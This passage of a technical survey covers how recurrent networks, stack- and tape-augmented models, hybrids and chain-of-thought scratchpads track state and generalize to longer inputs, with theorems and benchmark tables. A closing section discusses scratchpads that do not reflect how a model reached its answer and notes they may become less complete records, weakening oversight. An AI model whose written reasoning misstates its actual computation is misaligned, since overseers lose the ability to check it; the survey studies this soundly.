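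The wrap-around counters in the first row are surprising because Grazzi and colleagues had proved that a linear RNN without negative eigenvalues cannot compute parity. However, their proof assumes exact arithmetic, whereas computers round the results of their calculations.

The theorem's example uses a computer that stores every number as a multiple of 1/25. The network has β = 1 and k = (−3, 4)/5, and it reads a string consisting only of a's. Measured in units of 1/25, each a changes the state from (x, y) to ((16x + 12y)/25, (12x + 9y)/25). In exact arithmetic, the state (9, 8) becomes (9.6, 7.2) and then stays there, because the first update has already erased everything along k. But if the computer rounds each product to the nearest whole unit, the state keeps changing:

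```
from (9, 8)      16×9/25  → 6      12×8/25 → 4      sum 10
                 12×9/25  → 4       9×8/25 → 3      sum  7

from (10, 7)     16×10/25 → 6      12×7/25 → 3      sum  9
                 12×10/25 → 5       9×7/25 → 3      sum  8
```

The state alternates between (9, 8) and (10, 7), so it records whether the number of a's is even.

The way the arithmetic handles overflow also matters. If numbers that grew too large wrapped around to 0, as an odometer does, the network could use them as wrap-around counters. Nobody yet knows exactly which rules the version without negative eigenvalues can represent. The counting ability may matter in practice, since trained models of this kind did well on the wrap-around counters in StateBench, the same paper's benchmark.

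### From representing a rule to learning it

Mishra and colleagues tested several recurrent networks on S3, the task of tracking three objects through a sequence of rearrangements. They trained the networks on sequences of 128 steps and tested them on sequences of up to 512. S3 has only six states, and in theory all the networks can represent it.

| Network | Type | Result on S3 |
|---|---|---|
| Gated DeltaNet, negative eigenvalues allowed | Linear | Failed to learn the task |
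| Gated DeltaProduct, two reflections per step | Linear | Nearly perfect up to 256 steps, then declined |
| GRU, a simpler relative of the LSTM | Nonlinear | At least 99.5% up to 512 steps |
| M2RNN | Nonlinear | At least 99.5% up to 512 steps |

The DeltaProduct result is the clearest evidence that expressivity is not enough. A single DeltaProduct layer can represent S3, whereas Gated DeltaNet needs at least two layers.

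Mishra and colleagues designed M2RNN, a nonlinear RNN whose state is a matrix. It computes a proposed new state, Zₜ = tanh(Hₜ₋₁W + kₜvₜᵀ), and blends it with the old one using a gate fₜ between 0 and 1: Hₜ = fₜHₜ₋₁ + (1 − fₜ)Zₜ.

Error correction may explain the nonlinear networks' advantage. Suppose training a linear RNN on parity brings β to 1.99 instead of 2, so that each flip multiplies the signal by −0.99. After 128 flips, 28% of the signal remains, which could be enough for a correct answer, but after 512 flips only 0.6% remains. A nonlinear network can prevent this decay by restoring its signal at every step. *Complex KDA* cites two recent papers that find linear RNNs vulnerable to this accumulation of small errors.

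Linear RNNs can do much better with different training data. In *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*, Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026) turned the S5 problem into Python sessions in which commands rearrange five variables and occasional print statements show some of the current values. They trained models with 280 million parameters, gradually increasing the number of commands from 8 to 64. DeltaNet, the version of Gated DeltaNet without the gate α, learned to track the variables perfectly when β could reach 2, and generalized to longer sessions in all five training runs. A transformer and a DeltaNet limited to β ≤ 1 did not.

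The trained DeltaNet also appears to use the method the theory describes. One head in layer 12 consistently set β close to 2. When the researchers gradually limited that head to β ≤ 1, accuracy fell sharply, while doing the same to any other head made no difference.

Siems and colleagues found a further weakness when a log doesn't state every change. Suppose one entry shows only that Ana and Ben may have swapped duties, with probability one half, and the next shows that they did not. A network can represent its uncertainty as probabilities, which go from (1, 0) to (½, ½) after the first entry. The second entry rules out the swap and leaves (½, 0), which the network should rescale to (1, 0). A nonlinear RNN can do this after each episode, but a linear update cannot, because rescaling requires division. Without rescaling, the remaining number halves each time, and after 25 such episodes it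 is too small for the 16-bit half-precision format and becomes 0.

### Reading a sequence as a tree

Another way to combine fast training with recurrence is to learn the pairwise method. Pert, Alrajeh and Russo (2026), in *Length Generalization with Log-Depth Recurrent Units*, trained a small network that merges two neighbouring summaries into one. Their model, MLP-LDRU, applies this network to each pair of neighbouring symbols, then to each pair of results, until one summary is left. Every round uses the same weights, so a longer string needs more rounds but no new weights. Because the number of rounds grows with length, the TC0 bound on fixed-depth networks does not apply.

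The merging operation should be *associative*, meaning that merging A with B and then with C gives the same result as merging A with the combination of B and C. Finite-state updates always have this property. Pert and colleagues encourage associativity by basing the operation on addition and choosing suitable starting weights, but they don't enforce it.

They repeated the four regular tasks from the 2022 experiments with the same training and test lengths. The table shows average accuracy over three runs, in percent.

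| Task | RNN | LSTM | Gated DeltaNet | Transformer, randomised positions | MLP-LDRU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even Pairs | 77.4 | 100 | 52.2 | 91.5 | 100 |
| Modular Arithmetic | 100 | 100 | 76.5 | 31.4 | 100 |
| Parity Check | 100 | 100 | 53.4 | 49.9 | 100 |
| Cycle Navigation | 100 | 60.3 | 25.8 | 23.3 | 100 |

The lack of negative eigenvalues might explain some of Gated DeltaNet's low scores, but not all of them. In one of the additional tasks, the network only has to report the first symbol of the string, which is one of four letters. Either version of Gated DeltaNet can represent this write-once rule with enough layers. Gated DeltaNet scored 30.1%, compared with 25% for guessing, while the LSTM and MLP-LDRU scored 100%.

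MLP-LDRU was perfect on 18 of the 21 tasks. The other three required checking brackets nested up to 6, 8 or 12 levels deep, and on those it averaged between 96% and 98.5%. Training on longer strings raised these averages to at least 99.9%. Pert and colleagues conclude that training strings of 40 symbols didn't contain enough of the combinations that the network had to learn to merge.

The results are weaker beyond regular languages. On ListOps, a set of nested list calculations, every model lost accuracy on expressions longer than those in training, and two other tree-based networks did better than MLP-LDRU overall. MLP-LDRU also gives one answer for a whole string, while a language model must make a prediction at every position.

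### Olmo Hybrid

A recurrent state has a fixed size, so it cannot hold a list of unlimited length. Attention can look up any earlier entry but has trouble tracking changes. *Hybrid* models alternate recurrent and attention layers.

Merrill and colleagues proved that a hybrid of recurrent and attention layers can solve problems that neither an RNN nor a transformer can solve alone. In an office version of their example, a log begins with a long list of phone extensions and assigns five of them to staff. The staff then swap extensions many times, and the task is to say whether the extension Ana now holds is active. Gated DeltaNet layers, which are recurrent, can track the swaps, and an attention layer can look up Ana's extension in the list. A transformer cannot track the swaps at every length if TC0 and NC1 differ, and an RNN cannot store the whole list.

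With enough blank tokens added to the input as extra working space, hybrids can also solve every problem in NC1, including Boolean formula evaluation.

In small experiments on code-like versions of these tasks, the trained hybrids were almost perfect at every tested length, but only with negative eigenvalues. Without them, accuracy on tracking 128 updates to five variables fell to 36% for the hybrid and 22% for the pure Gated DeltaNet, where guessing would give 20%. On the combined task, the hybrid without them scored 57%, where guessing would give 50%.

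The researchers then trained Olmo Hybrid, a language model with 7 billion parameters, and compared it with Olmo 3, a transformer of nearly the same size. Olmo Hybrid has three Gated DeltaNet layers for every attention layer. It matched Olmo 3's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, after training on 49% fewer tokens. On RULER, a test of finding and using information in long texts, it scored 85.0 at 64,000 tokens, while Olmo 3 scored 70.9. Part of that gain came from a different method of adapting the model to long texts. When both models used the same method, Olmo Hybrid scored 76.9.

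It is less clear that state tracking caused these improvements. Merrill and colleagues suggest that ordinary text contains many small tasks, and that when a model can't represent one of them exactly, it must learn a large table of cases, which takes more data. But smaller hybrids without negative eigenvalues improved with scale at almost the same rate as those with them, which Merrill and colleagues acknowledge may conflict with their explanation. Likewise, Complex KDA tracked state better than ordinary KDA but performed about the same at language modeling.

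Olmo Hybrid did not learn to track rearrangements from ordinary training either; it did no better than guessing on that level of StateBench. An architecture that can represent the duty roster still has to be trained to do so.

### Stacks that training can adjust

An ordinary stack either pushes or pops. Gradient-based training works by making small adjustments, and there is nothing between the two to adjust. A *differentiable* stack therefore performs every operation at once and blends the results. At each step, the network chooses three weights that add up to 1: p for push, q for pop and r for no-op, which leaves the stack alone. If s[0] is the top of the stack, the new value at depth i is

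new s[i] = p · s[i−1] + q · s[i+1] + r · s[i].

At the top, the incoming symbol takes the place of s[i−1]. Armand Joulin and Tomas Mikolov introduced this design in 2015.

The example below reverses the string abb, with a encoded as +1, b as −1 and an empty place as 0. The network pushes the three symbols, then alternates between reading the top and popping. The left column uses exact operations. In the right column, every push or pop has a weight of 0.9, and the remaining 0.1 goes to no-op.

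```
                      exact            with weights of 0.9
push a             +1   0   0         +0.90   0      0
push b             −1  +1   0         −0.81  +0.81   0
push b             −1  −1  +1         −0.98  −0.65  +0.73
read b, then pop   −1  +1   0         −0.68  +0.59  +0.07
read b, then pop   +1   0   0         +0.46  +0.12  +0.01
read a
```

Both versions output bba, but in the blurred one the last reading is less than half as strong as the first. The blurring gets worse with longer strings. Even with weights of 0.99, after 500 pushes only about 0.7% of the first symbol's value is at the right depth, and the rest has spread over the places above it. Training can bring the weights much closer to 0 and 1, and it must have done so in the 2022 experiments, where the Stack-RNN perfectly reversed strings of up to 500 symbols.

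A network with a stack sometimes has to choose an operation before the input shows which one is right. To recognise a palindrome such as abba, it has to push the first half and compare the second half with it, but nothing marks the middle. After ab, the next b could belong to either half. A *nondeterministic* stack tracks all the possible sequences of operations and gives each a weight, so the network can postpone the decision. This lets it recognise all context-free languages, rather than only the deterministic ones, where the next operation is always clear.

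DuSell and Cotterell (2025), in *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks*, tested whether stacks also affect which rule a network learns when several fit the training data. One task was to turn statements into questions, such as "The dog can bark" into "Can the dog bark?" This example fits both "move the main auxiliary verb" and "move the first auxiliary verb". The two rules give different questions for a sentence such as "The dog that can bark will run", but the training data contained no questions of this kind. Transformers with nondeterministic stacks followed the grammatical rule most often. In one case, a stack-augmented model got 32% of the complete questions right on average, while models in earlier work typically got none. A suitable memory can therefore steer learning towards the intended rule, although 32% is far from reliable.

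### Tapes and the Neural Turing Machine

Unlike a stack, a tape lets the network return to any stored item without first removing others. The best-known early design is the Neural Turing Machine, which Alex Graves, Greg Wayne and Ivo Danihelka of DeepMind published in 2014. A controller network reads from and writes to a table of memory slots. It can find a slot by its content, as attention does, or move one step forwards or backwards from the last slot it used. Each choice is a set of weights over all the slots, so reading returns a blend of their contents and writing changes many slots slightly.

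The Tape-RNN in the 2022 experiments is the same kind of network, and blurred movements along its tape cause the same trouble as blurred pushes onto a stack. If the network is off by one place while copying a list, every later entry will be in the wrong position.

Two stacks can simulate a tape. One holds everything to the left of the current position, and the other holds everything to the right. Moving one step along the tape takes an item from one stack and puts it on the other. A finite controller with two exact, unlimited stacks can therefore compute anything a Turing machine can.

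### Stacks inside transformers

Brian DuSell and David Chiang added stacks to transformers in 2024 by replacing attention in some layers with a differentiable stack. *STACKTRANS* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) left attention unchanged and placed stacks between the layers. Each stack stores the internal representations of tokens and uses the push, pop and no-op update described above. Reading only the top item made training unstable, so the model reads a weighted average of the whole stack.

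Zhang and colleagues tested the model on tasks from the 2022 study. The scores are percentages.

| Task | Level | Stack-RNN | Transformer | StackTrans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity Check | Regular | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| Cycle Navigation | Regular | 100 | 20 | 100 |
| Reverse String | Context-free | 80 | 55 | 100 |
| Modular Arithmetic with brackets | Context-free | 42 | 30 | 60 |
| Missing Duplicate | Context-sensitive | 67 | 53 | 100 |
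| Bucket Sort | Context-sensitive | 75 | 79 | 89 |
| Binary Addition | Context-sensitive | 51 | 48 | 48 |

The stack made a large difference on most of these tasks, but not on binary addition, and many errors remained in arithmetic with brackets. The comparison may slightly overstate StackTrans's advantage, because some of the other networks did worse here than in 2022, when the Stack-RNN's best score on Reverse String was 100%.

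Zhang and colleagues also trained language models of this kind with 360 million to 7 billion parameters. They report that the smallest performed at least as well as some models two to three times its size.

A language model with a stack can still be weaker than a pushdown automaton. In *Transcript-Managed Transformers*, Salishev (2026) points out two compromises in StackTrans. Its stack has a small fixed size and discards any overflow. To allow parallel training, its stack operations also run through the layers of a single token instead of from one token to the next. Either compromise limits the stack to finitely many possible contents, so Salishev classes the trained model as a finite-state machine. Such a model could still check nested authorisations, but only up to a fixed depth.

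### Using the transcript as a stack

Salishev proposes making a stack from the text a model has already written. The model sees only a fixed number of the most recent blocks of its transcript. If it can only add blocks, it is a finite-state machine however long the transcript becomes, because it cannot access anything that has left the visible window. The same holds for any fixed team of such models that can only add, copy and pass on visible blocks.

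Salishev shows that if the model can also delete its newest block, bringing an older one back into view, it has the power of a deterministic pushdown automaton. For example, it can check nested authorisations by adding a block whenever a clerk opens an authorisation and deleting the newest block whenever a clerk closes one. The newest remaining block then shows which authorisation has to close next. Two transcripts that allow such deletions give the power of a Turing machine, whether they belong to one model or to two models under a common controller.

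These deletions are exact, so they avoid the blurring of differentiable stacks. But the theorems describe what a suitable model could do, and Salishev notes that training may not produce one. If the model deletes the wrong block, an exact stack will preserve the mistake. The finite-state limit also doesn't apply to a model that can read its whole growing transcript.

### Speed and the models in use

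Extra memory usually makes training less parallel. Linear RNNs keep most of the training speed by giving up the nonlinear step that corrects errors. Mishra and colleagues suggest using nonlinear layers sparingly. In a hybrid model, they found that replacing one recurrent layer with a nonlinear M2RNN layer improved accuracy about as much as replacing all of them, and training speed stayed within 6% of the original.

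They also dispute the common view that nonlinearity makes older RNNs poor language models. An LSTM's state is a single list of numbers, whereas a modern linear RNN's is a matrix. They gave a nonlinear RNN a matrix state too, and their 7-billion-parameter hybrid predicted text better than the equivalent Gated DeltaNet hybrid, despite having a recurrent state one third the size.

Several companies have adopted linear recurrent layers. Nvidia's Nemotron-H combines Mamba-2 layers with attention. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and Qwen 3.5 use Gated DeltaNet, and Moonshot's Kimi Linear uses KDA. By September 2026, Upstage, Z.ai and inclusionAI had also adopted KDA in recent models. One reason is that these layers use less memory. For a text of 32,000 tokens, a Gated DeltaNet layer in Olmo Hybrid stores about 1 megabyte, while a comparable full attention layer stores 128 to 512 megabytes.

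These hybrids do not have stacks, which are still found mostly in research models. Merrill and colleagues note that Qwen3-Next, Qwen 3.5 and Kimi Linear also leave out negative eigenvalues, which let a recurrent layer follow the duty roster.

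## Scratchpads: writing the intermediate steps down

A transformer can also gain memory without changing its architecture. A language model generates one token at a time and reads each token back before generating the next, so anything it writes before its answer can serve as notes. Researchers call these notes a scratchpad or a chain of thought.

Writing down intermediate steps also lets the model do more computation in sequence. Each token takes a full pass through the layers, and later passes can use that token. LLaMA 7B runs through 32 layers in sequence if it answers at once, but about 16,000 if it first writes 500 tokens. Because this number grows with the length of the text, the TC0 bound on a single pass no longer applies to the whole computation.

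For the duty roster, the model could write out who holds which duty after each swap. Each new line depends only on the line before it and the next swap in the log. With 120 possible arrangements and ten possible swaps, there are 1,200 cases to learn, however long the log is. But the model also has to find the right line and the right swap in a growing text, which causes much of the trouble with scratchpads.

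Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) point out in *Show Your Work* that writing the state down also stops small numerical errors from building up, because every token comes from a fixed set and the state is rounded to an exact value. Linear RNNs lack such a correction. But if the model writes the wrong token, it reads that mistake back in later steps.

### What a scratchpad can express

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how a transformer's expressive power depends on the number of intermediate steps it writes. The last row of the table comes from the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026).

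| Steps written for an input of length n | What transformers can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| Proportional to log n | Only problems that a Turing machine can solve with memory proportional to log n |
| Proportional to n | All regular languages, and nothing beyond the context-sensitive ones |
| Up to a fixed power of n | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |
| No limit | Anything a Turing machine can compute |

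A logarithmic scratchpad would have about nine steps for a log of 500 entries, and Merrill and Sabharwal found no concrete problem where so few steps help. A linear scratchpad is enough for the duty roster, but it cannot cover all context-free languages unless someone finds a way to parse them in roughly quadratic time.

The general result relies on a transformer that simulates a Turing machine, writing one token for each step. Each token records the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. Attention adds up the moves to find the machine's current position on the tape. It then finds the symbol there by looking up what the machine wrote the last time it was at that position.

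Matching two places is difficult because attention produces averages. If the machine is at place 3 after 6 steps, the average move is 3/6, but if it is there after 12 steps, the average is 3/12. The transformer therefore keeps a second number, 1/6 or 1/12, and applies layer normalisation to the combination:

φ(x, y) = layer_norm(x, y, −x, −y)

Layer normalisation removes differences in overall size. The pairs (3/6, 1/6) and (3/12, 1/12) are both multiples of (3, 1), so they give the same vector φ. The inner product of two such vectors is 1 if the places match and less than 1 otherwise.

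The difference can be tiny. For places 300 and 301, the inner product is about 0.99999999994, which rounds to 1 in standard 32-bit floating point. Merrill and Sabharwal allow the number of bits to grow with the logarithm of the text's length and assume attention that always selects the highest score exactly. Their proof shows that suitable weights exist in this idealised setting, but not that an ordinary model has them.

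In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) studied transformers with a fixed number of bits of precision. They proved that such a transformer can use T written steps to compute anything that a circuit with T gates can, provided that its width grows with the logarithm of the input's length. Roughly speaking, it can work out the gates one after another. With only a logarithmic number of steps, it stays in AC0 and still cannot compute parity. In experiments on harder problems, including the S5 word problem, transformers with few layers succeeded once they could write out the steps. Without those steps, they needed many layers or failed altogether.

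The transformer can also be quite small. *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) constructs one with five layers that evaluates bracketed arithmetic expressions modulo a prime number. It rewrites the expression after each operation. Modulo 11, (2 + 3) × (4 − 1) becomes 5 × (4 − 1), then 5 × 3, then 4. The width stays the same for longer expressions, although the weights may grow. Unless TC0 equals NC1, a transformer of fixed depth and polynomial size cannot give the answer at every length without these intermediate steps.

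*A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026) proved that transformers can solve strictly more problems with a budget of n^1.01 steps than with one proportional to n. The same holds when any larger budget is raised to any power above 1. Earlier simulation arguments could only separate budgets as far apart as t and t⁹, because a Turing machine needs many extra steps to simulate a transformer. Le and colleagues narrowed the gap by padding inputs with blank symbols. If a slightly larger budget never helped, applying that assumption repeatedly to padded inputs would show that a much larger budget never helped either, which contradicts the wider separation. So no budget proportional to the length of a case file is enough for every possible procedure, and this result does not depend on an unproved assumption about circuits.

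These theorems explain why writing down intermediate steps helps, but they are less useful for predicting when a particular model will need to do it. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) discusses a 2024 theorem by Chen, Peng and Wu that guarantees failure in a single pass when H × d × p is at most n^(1/2^(4L)). Here n is the input length, H the number of attention heads, d their dimension, p the precision in bits and L the number of layers. Even for one layer with 32 heads, dimension 128 and 16-bit numbers, n would have to be at least about 10⁷⁷, so the theorem does not explain why a model fails on a log of 40 entries.

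### The first tests on longer inputs

Nye and colleagues tested whether scratchpads help with longer inputs by teaching pretrained language models to add. They fine-tuned the models, meaning that they continued training on examples of the task, with numbers of one to eight digits. Their scratchpad follows the method taught in schools. For 29 + 57, it contains:

```
still to add      digits found      carry
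2 9 + 5 7                             0
2 + 5             6                   1
                  8 6                 0
```

They then tested the models on longer numbers, with nine and ten digits. Without a scratchpad, models of every size up to 1 billion parameters failed completely. With a scratchpad, accuracy rose steadily with model size.

The scratchpad examples also contain more information to learn from, which might have explained the difference. To check, Nye and colleagues took models trained with a scratchpad and trained them further to answer directly. The scratchpad training gave no significant benefit, so the models seem to have needed to write the steps at test time.

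The test numbers were only two digits longer than those in training. In *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models*, Anil, Wu and colleagues (2022) tested larger increases in length and got less encouraging results. They used Google's LaMDA language models on two tasks. One was parity, with strings of up to about 20 bits in training and up to 40 in testing. The other was working out the final value of a variable in a short program, with 3 to 8 operations in training and up to 19 in testing. They compared fine-tuning with prompting, which leaves the weights unchanged and puts a few solved examples before the question.

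| Method | Training lengths | Longer inputs | Better with larger models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Nearly perfect | Poor | No |
| Prompting | Poor | Poor | No |
| Fine-tuning and prompting | Nearly perfect | Poor | No |
| Fine-tuning and scratchpad | Nearly perfect | Poor | No |
| Prompting and scratchpad | Fair | Fair | Yes |
| All three | Nearly perfect | Nearly perfect on parity only | Yes |

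The fine-tuned models ranged from 244 million to 64 billion parameters, but size made little difference on longer inputs. Training with a scratchpad did not solve the problem either. When a string was longer than those in training, the models made mistakes even in the first few steps, which they had practised many times on shorter strings.

Anil and colleagues looked for the cause by hiding parts of the text. A model needs only the previous entry and the next input bit to write the next entry in a parity scratchpad. When the researchers hid everything else, the models generalised perfectly, so they had learned the step but could not reliably pick out the two tokens it required. Irrelevant tokens in the input did more harm than irrelevant tokens in the scratchpad. Padding the text to make the distances between tokens familiar helped but left many errors, so unfamiliar distances were only part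 of the problem.

How a model represents positions still matters when it uses a scratchpad. *The Role of Sparsity for Length Generalization in Transformers* (2025) reports experiments in which models were trained on parity with a scratchpad, using strings of 10 to 40 bits, and tested on strings of up to 200. Generalisation became much worse when the researchers replaced their own position scheme, which links the positions of tokens that belong together.

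Prompting worked better for parity when Anil and colleagues turned the task into a story about a coin. Each line of the story gave a number and a name, such as "(3) Then Ward flips", and the model recorded in a matching line whether the coin now showed heads or tails. After examples with four flips, the largest model could often follow stories with 20. The numbers and names may have helped it match each line of its scratchpad to the right line of the story.

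Anil and colleagues conclude that such templates extend to arbitrary lengths, but 20 flips are not enough to establish that. Adding fine-tuning improved results on the coin task but not on the programs, where the original model had been weak. The error rate per step stayed roughly constant on the coin task, and even a small constant rate makes a mistake likely in a long enough procedure.

Feng and colleagues obtained better results from training alone. Their three-layer transformers were nearly perfect on all four tasks when they wrote out the steps, including on one task that required solutions of about 500 tokens. Models that answered directly mostly scored below 60%. A model trained with a scratchpad on expressions with up to 15 operators still did well on expressions with 16 to 18. These are at most 20% longer than the training expressions, so the result does not conflict with the failures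 Anil and colleagues found at about twice the training length.

### Scratchpads that carry over to longer inputs

Kraus and colleagues explained these failures theoretically. They extended Huang and colleagues' idealised learner to scratchpads, so that it must predict every next token in correct scratchpads and then continue longer ones. As before, if a C-RASP program for the task exists, the learner is guaranteed to succeed once the training texts are long enough.

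They proved that if a C-RASP program can write the scratchpad and the answer, the rule is in TC0, however long the scratchpad is and even if the program can use periodic and local tests. So although a linear scratchpad is enough to *express* the duty roster, if TC0 and NC1 differ, no scratchpad of this kind comes with a guarantee that the learner will carry the rule over to arbitrarily long logs.

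The proof again divides the work between two clerks. The first has the log, and the second has to write the scratchpad without seeing it. The program uses the log only through a fixed set of counts, so the second clerk needs only those counts, including their values at the last few positions. If there are three counts, logs of 500 entries can produce at most 501³, or about 126 million, different messages, but with three kinds of event there are more than 10²³⁸ such logs.

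A threshold circuit can compute the counts and look up the final answer in a table with one row for each possible message. The number of rows is at most a fixed power of the log's length, so the circuit stays within TC0. If the counts don't preserve the order of the swaps, writing more steps afterwards can't recover it.

The theorem assumes a fixed vocabulary and either no positional encoding or one learned vector per position. Kraus and colleagues expect the same failure with rotary encoding, because C-RASP programs with positional tests can also express transformers of that type. A model may still follow a rule outside TC0 at two or three times its training length, but it must fail at some greater lengths.

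### Parity as a series of changes

Parity is in TC0, so the theorem does not exclude it, but the format of the scratchpad matters. The obvious format records the parity so far after every bit. For the string 1101, the entries are odd, even, even, odd. To write the third entry, a model has to find the third bit, and the distance back to it grows with the length of the string.

Kraus and colleagues found a format that a C-RASP program can write. It records an initial "even" and then only the changes, so 1101 gives even, odd, even, odd. With E for even and O for odd, the model proceeds like this:

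```
1s in input     letters so far     what comes next
3               none               E
3               E                  O
3               E O                E
3               E O E              O
3               E O E O            stop, and answer O
```

The model starts with E and alternates until it has written one more letter than there are 1s in the input. It then repeats the last letter as its answer. It never has to find a particular bit.

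The scratchpad here records a C-RASP program's earlier results in the text, so the program only has to read the previous token. Without a scratchpad, it cannot refer to those results.

With this format, the model doesn't have to search for a particular bit, but it still has to stop at exactly the right point. That means comparing two counts that differ by one, and attention has trouble with such small differences in long texts.

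### Position markers and a log of changes

For rules outside TC0, Kraus and colleagues let the vocabulary grow with the input. They proved that a scratchpad can then simulate any Turing machine in a form that the idealised learner generalises to longer inputs. Their construction has to find a particular place in the text and the latest value written there, and C-RASP can do neither.

They solve the first by giving each place on the tape its own marker, which they call a signpost token. The model can find a place by looking for its marker. To solve the second, they record both the old and the new value at every change. Suppose Ana starts on phones, and a log records these changes to her duty:

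```
phones → post
post → accounts
accounts → post

duty          at start     changes to     changes from     balance
phones           1             0               1              0
post             0             2               1              1
accounts         0             1               1              0
```

The duty with a balance of 1 is the current one, so Ana is on post. A program can work this out by counting, without finding the latest entry. The same shortcut works for approval settings that are recorded only when they change.

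For a one-tape machine, each step takes four tokens: the machine's state, the marker for its current place, a separator, and the change made there. The scratchpad therefore grows only in proportion to the machine's running time. This doesn't contradict the TC0 result, because the program can keep a separate count for every marker, and as the number of markers grows, a fixed set of counts no longer summarises the text.

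A model that can read N tokens needs at most N/2 markers, so a limited vocabulary is enough. Starting the numbering at a random point during training lets short examples also teach the model to use markers it will need for longer ones. Ruoss and colleagues applied much the same idea to positions.

### Tests of the new formats

Kraus and colleagues trained small transformers with 25 million parameters on texts with task lengths up to 30 and tested them on lengths up to 60. Length is the number of bits for parity, operators and truth values for Boolean formulas, and swaps for S5.

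| Task | Scratchpad | Result beyond length 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Parity | Running answer after every bit | Failed |
| Parity | Changes only | Reliable up to 60 |
| Boolean formulas | Truth values only | Much weaker than with markers |
| Boolean formulas | Truth values with markers | Clear improvement |
| S5 | Full arrangement after every swap | Weakest of the three S5 formats |
| S5 | Full arrangement with markers | Generalised up to about 51 |
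| S5 | Markers and changes | Best of the three S5 formats |

The researchers examined the first mistake in each scratchpad for a simpler version of S5 with only two kinds of object. As intended, markers greatly reduced copying errors, such as selecting the wrong swap. On longer inputs, most of the remaining errors were wrong updates to the arrangement, and recording changes kept those low, as it was meant to.

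The results are weaker evidence about ordinary training. Kraus and colleagues report the best three of seven random seeds, chosen using validation examples that included lengths up to 60. The S5 models also needed extra help, with training that gave more weight to the most important tokens and, in the format with changes, a long final comparison of counts for each object. When the researchers trained S5 models on lengths up to 50, only one seed generalised, which they attribute to too little training.

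The markers for Boolean formulas also contain part of the solution. They number the parts of a formula in the order of evaluation and label each operator with the numbers of the parts it combines, so whoever adds them has already worked out how the brackets nest. A program that could add such markers to an office policy with nested exceptions would be close to being able to apply the policy itself.

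The researchers also tried the formats on three pretrained models: Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral Small 24B and Llama 3.3 70B. They used ordinary numbers as markers and gave each model five worked examples. On Boolean formulas and S5, the markers generally improved accuracy at lengths from 10 to 30, and the gains were larger at greater lengths. Without markers, the models sometimes did worse than random guessing because they stopped following the required format.

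In a further test without a scratchpad, the models had to give the final values of several variables immediately after a list of assignments. They did much better when comments in the list recorded each change, such as "9 → 0". A company could do the same in its case files by recording the old value beside the new one, whether or not its model writes out its reasoning. However, the models were fairly small by current standards, and the test inputs were short.

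### Other ways to make the steps easier to find

Position markers build on an older idea called *index hints*. An index hint is a label that appears both beside an item in the input and where the model uses that item. The list 7 3 7 4 is hard to copy by matching symbols because 7 appears twice. With hints, it becomes a7 b3 c7 d4. After writing c, the model can find the only other c and copy the 7 that follows it. This requires enough different labels for the longest list, and the model must have learned to use all of them.

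*How Far Can Transformers Reason?* introduced *inductive scratchpads*, which limit what the model can consult. The model computes each new state from the question and the previous state, while attention ignores older states. This resembles the experiment in which Anil and colleagues hid irrelevant tokens, but part of the restriction is permanent. The method suits rules whose whole state fits in one entry, such as the duty roster, but it doesn't help the model find the right swap in a long question.

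In 2025, Kaiying Hou and colleagues proposed *Turing Programs*, a scratchpad format in which each step copies the previous contents of the tape with a small change. To make copying reliable, they exclude inputs and scratchpads in which short sequences of symbols repeat. Kraus and colleagues object that, with this restriction, the format cannot simulate some Turing machines. A case file full of identical payment amounts would violate the restriction.

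In 2026, Hongjian Jiang and colleagues gave the first proof that scratchpads which carry over to longer inputs can simulate any Turing machine, but they used a special positional encoding that language models do not yet have. In 2025, Yu Huang and colleagues proved that gradient descent, the usual training method, can learn to track rearrangements in a way that extends to longer sequences. Their proof requires a new label for each step.

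### Shorter scratchpads in hybrid models

A model with a recurrent state may need to write less. Steifer (2026), in *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders*, proved this for a task that combines parity and lookup. The model reads n bits and then a position j. It must give the bit at position j if the number of 1s is even, and the opposite bit if it is odd. Similarly, a clerk might need to check how many times a setting was switched before interpreting a log entry.

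| Model | Scratchpad needed |
|---|---|
| Gated DeltaNet and attention together | None |
| Attention only | At least some fixed power of the input's length |
| Gated DeltaNet only, with a state much smaller than the input | No length is enough |

The hybrid needs one Gated DeltaNet layer to track parity and two attention layers to find the requested bit. Steifer writes each bit twice so that the recurrent layer can track parity without negative eigenvalues. All three results assume a fixed number of bits per number, but none depends on an unproved assumption about circuit classes.

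A scratchpad doesn't help the purely recurrent model because that model cannot reread the log. By the time the required entry is known, the model has only its state, and its notes can't restore anything the state has lost. The state therefore needs at least n − 1 bits. In practice, this limit is fairly loose. A single Gated DeltaNet layer in Olmo Hybrid stores about 1 megabyte, or 8 million bits, far more than a 500-bit log requires.

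The theorem also doesn't establish how much less a hybrid would need to write on real tasks. It gives no specific exponent for the attention-only model, and it concerns what a model could do with suitable weights, not what it would learn in training.

### Whether the model does its work in the scratchpad

A scratchpad can make a model's work easier to check. If a model writes the roster after every swap, a reviewer can compare each line with the one before it and find the first mistake. This works as a check on the answer only if the model uses those lines to reach the answer.

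A model can give the right answer even when the steps it writes down are wrong. Nye and colleagues trained a model to write out what happens as a Python program runs. After training on a small set of programs, it gave the right output in 24.6% of examples, but the full record of the run was correct in only 6.7%. Almost three quarters of its correct answers came with a faulty record. With much more training data, the output was right in 46.0% of examples and the full record in 41.9%.

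The steps may also help for reasons unrelated to their content. Li and colleagues cite studies in which worked examples with wrong reasoning still improved a model's answers. To test whether a model depends on its scratchpad, researchers can change an intermediate line and see whether the final answer changes to match. If Ana's duty changes in line 200 but the final roster stays the same, the model probably got the answer some other way.

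A model that can do more of a task in a single pass has less need to write down its steps, so scratchpads may become less complete records as models improve. The UK AI Security Institute's report *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* uses 25 expert interviews to examine how well today's oversight methods would work as models become more capable, and how those methods could deteriorate.

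## How current language models carry out long procedures

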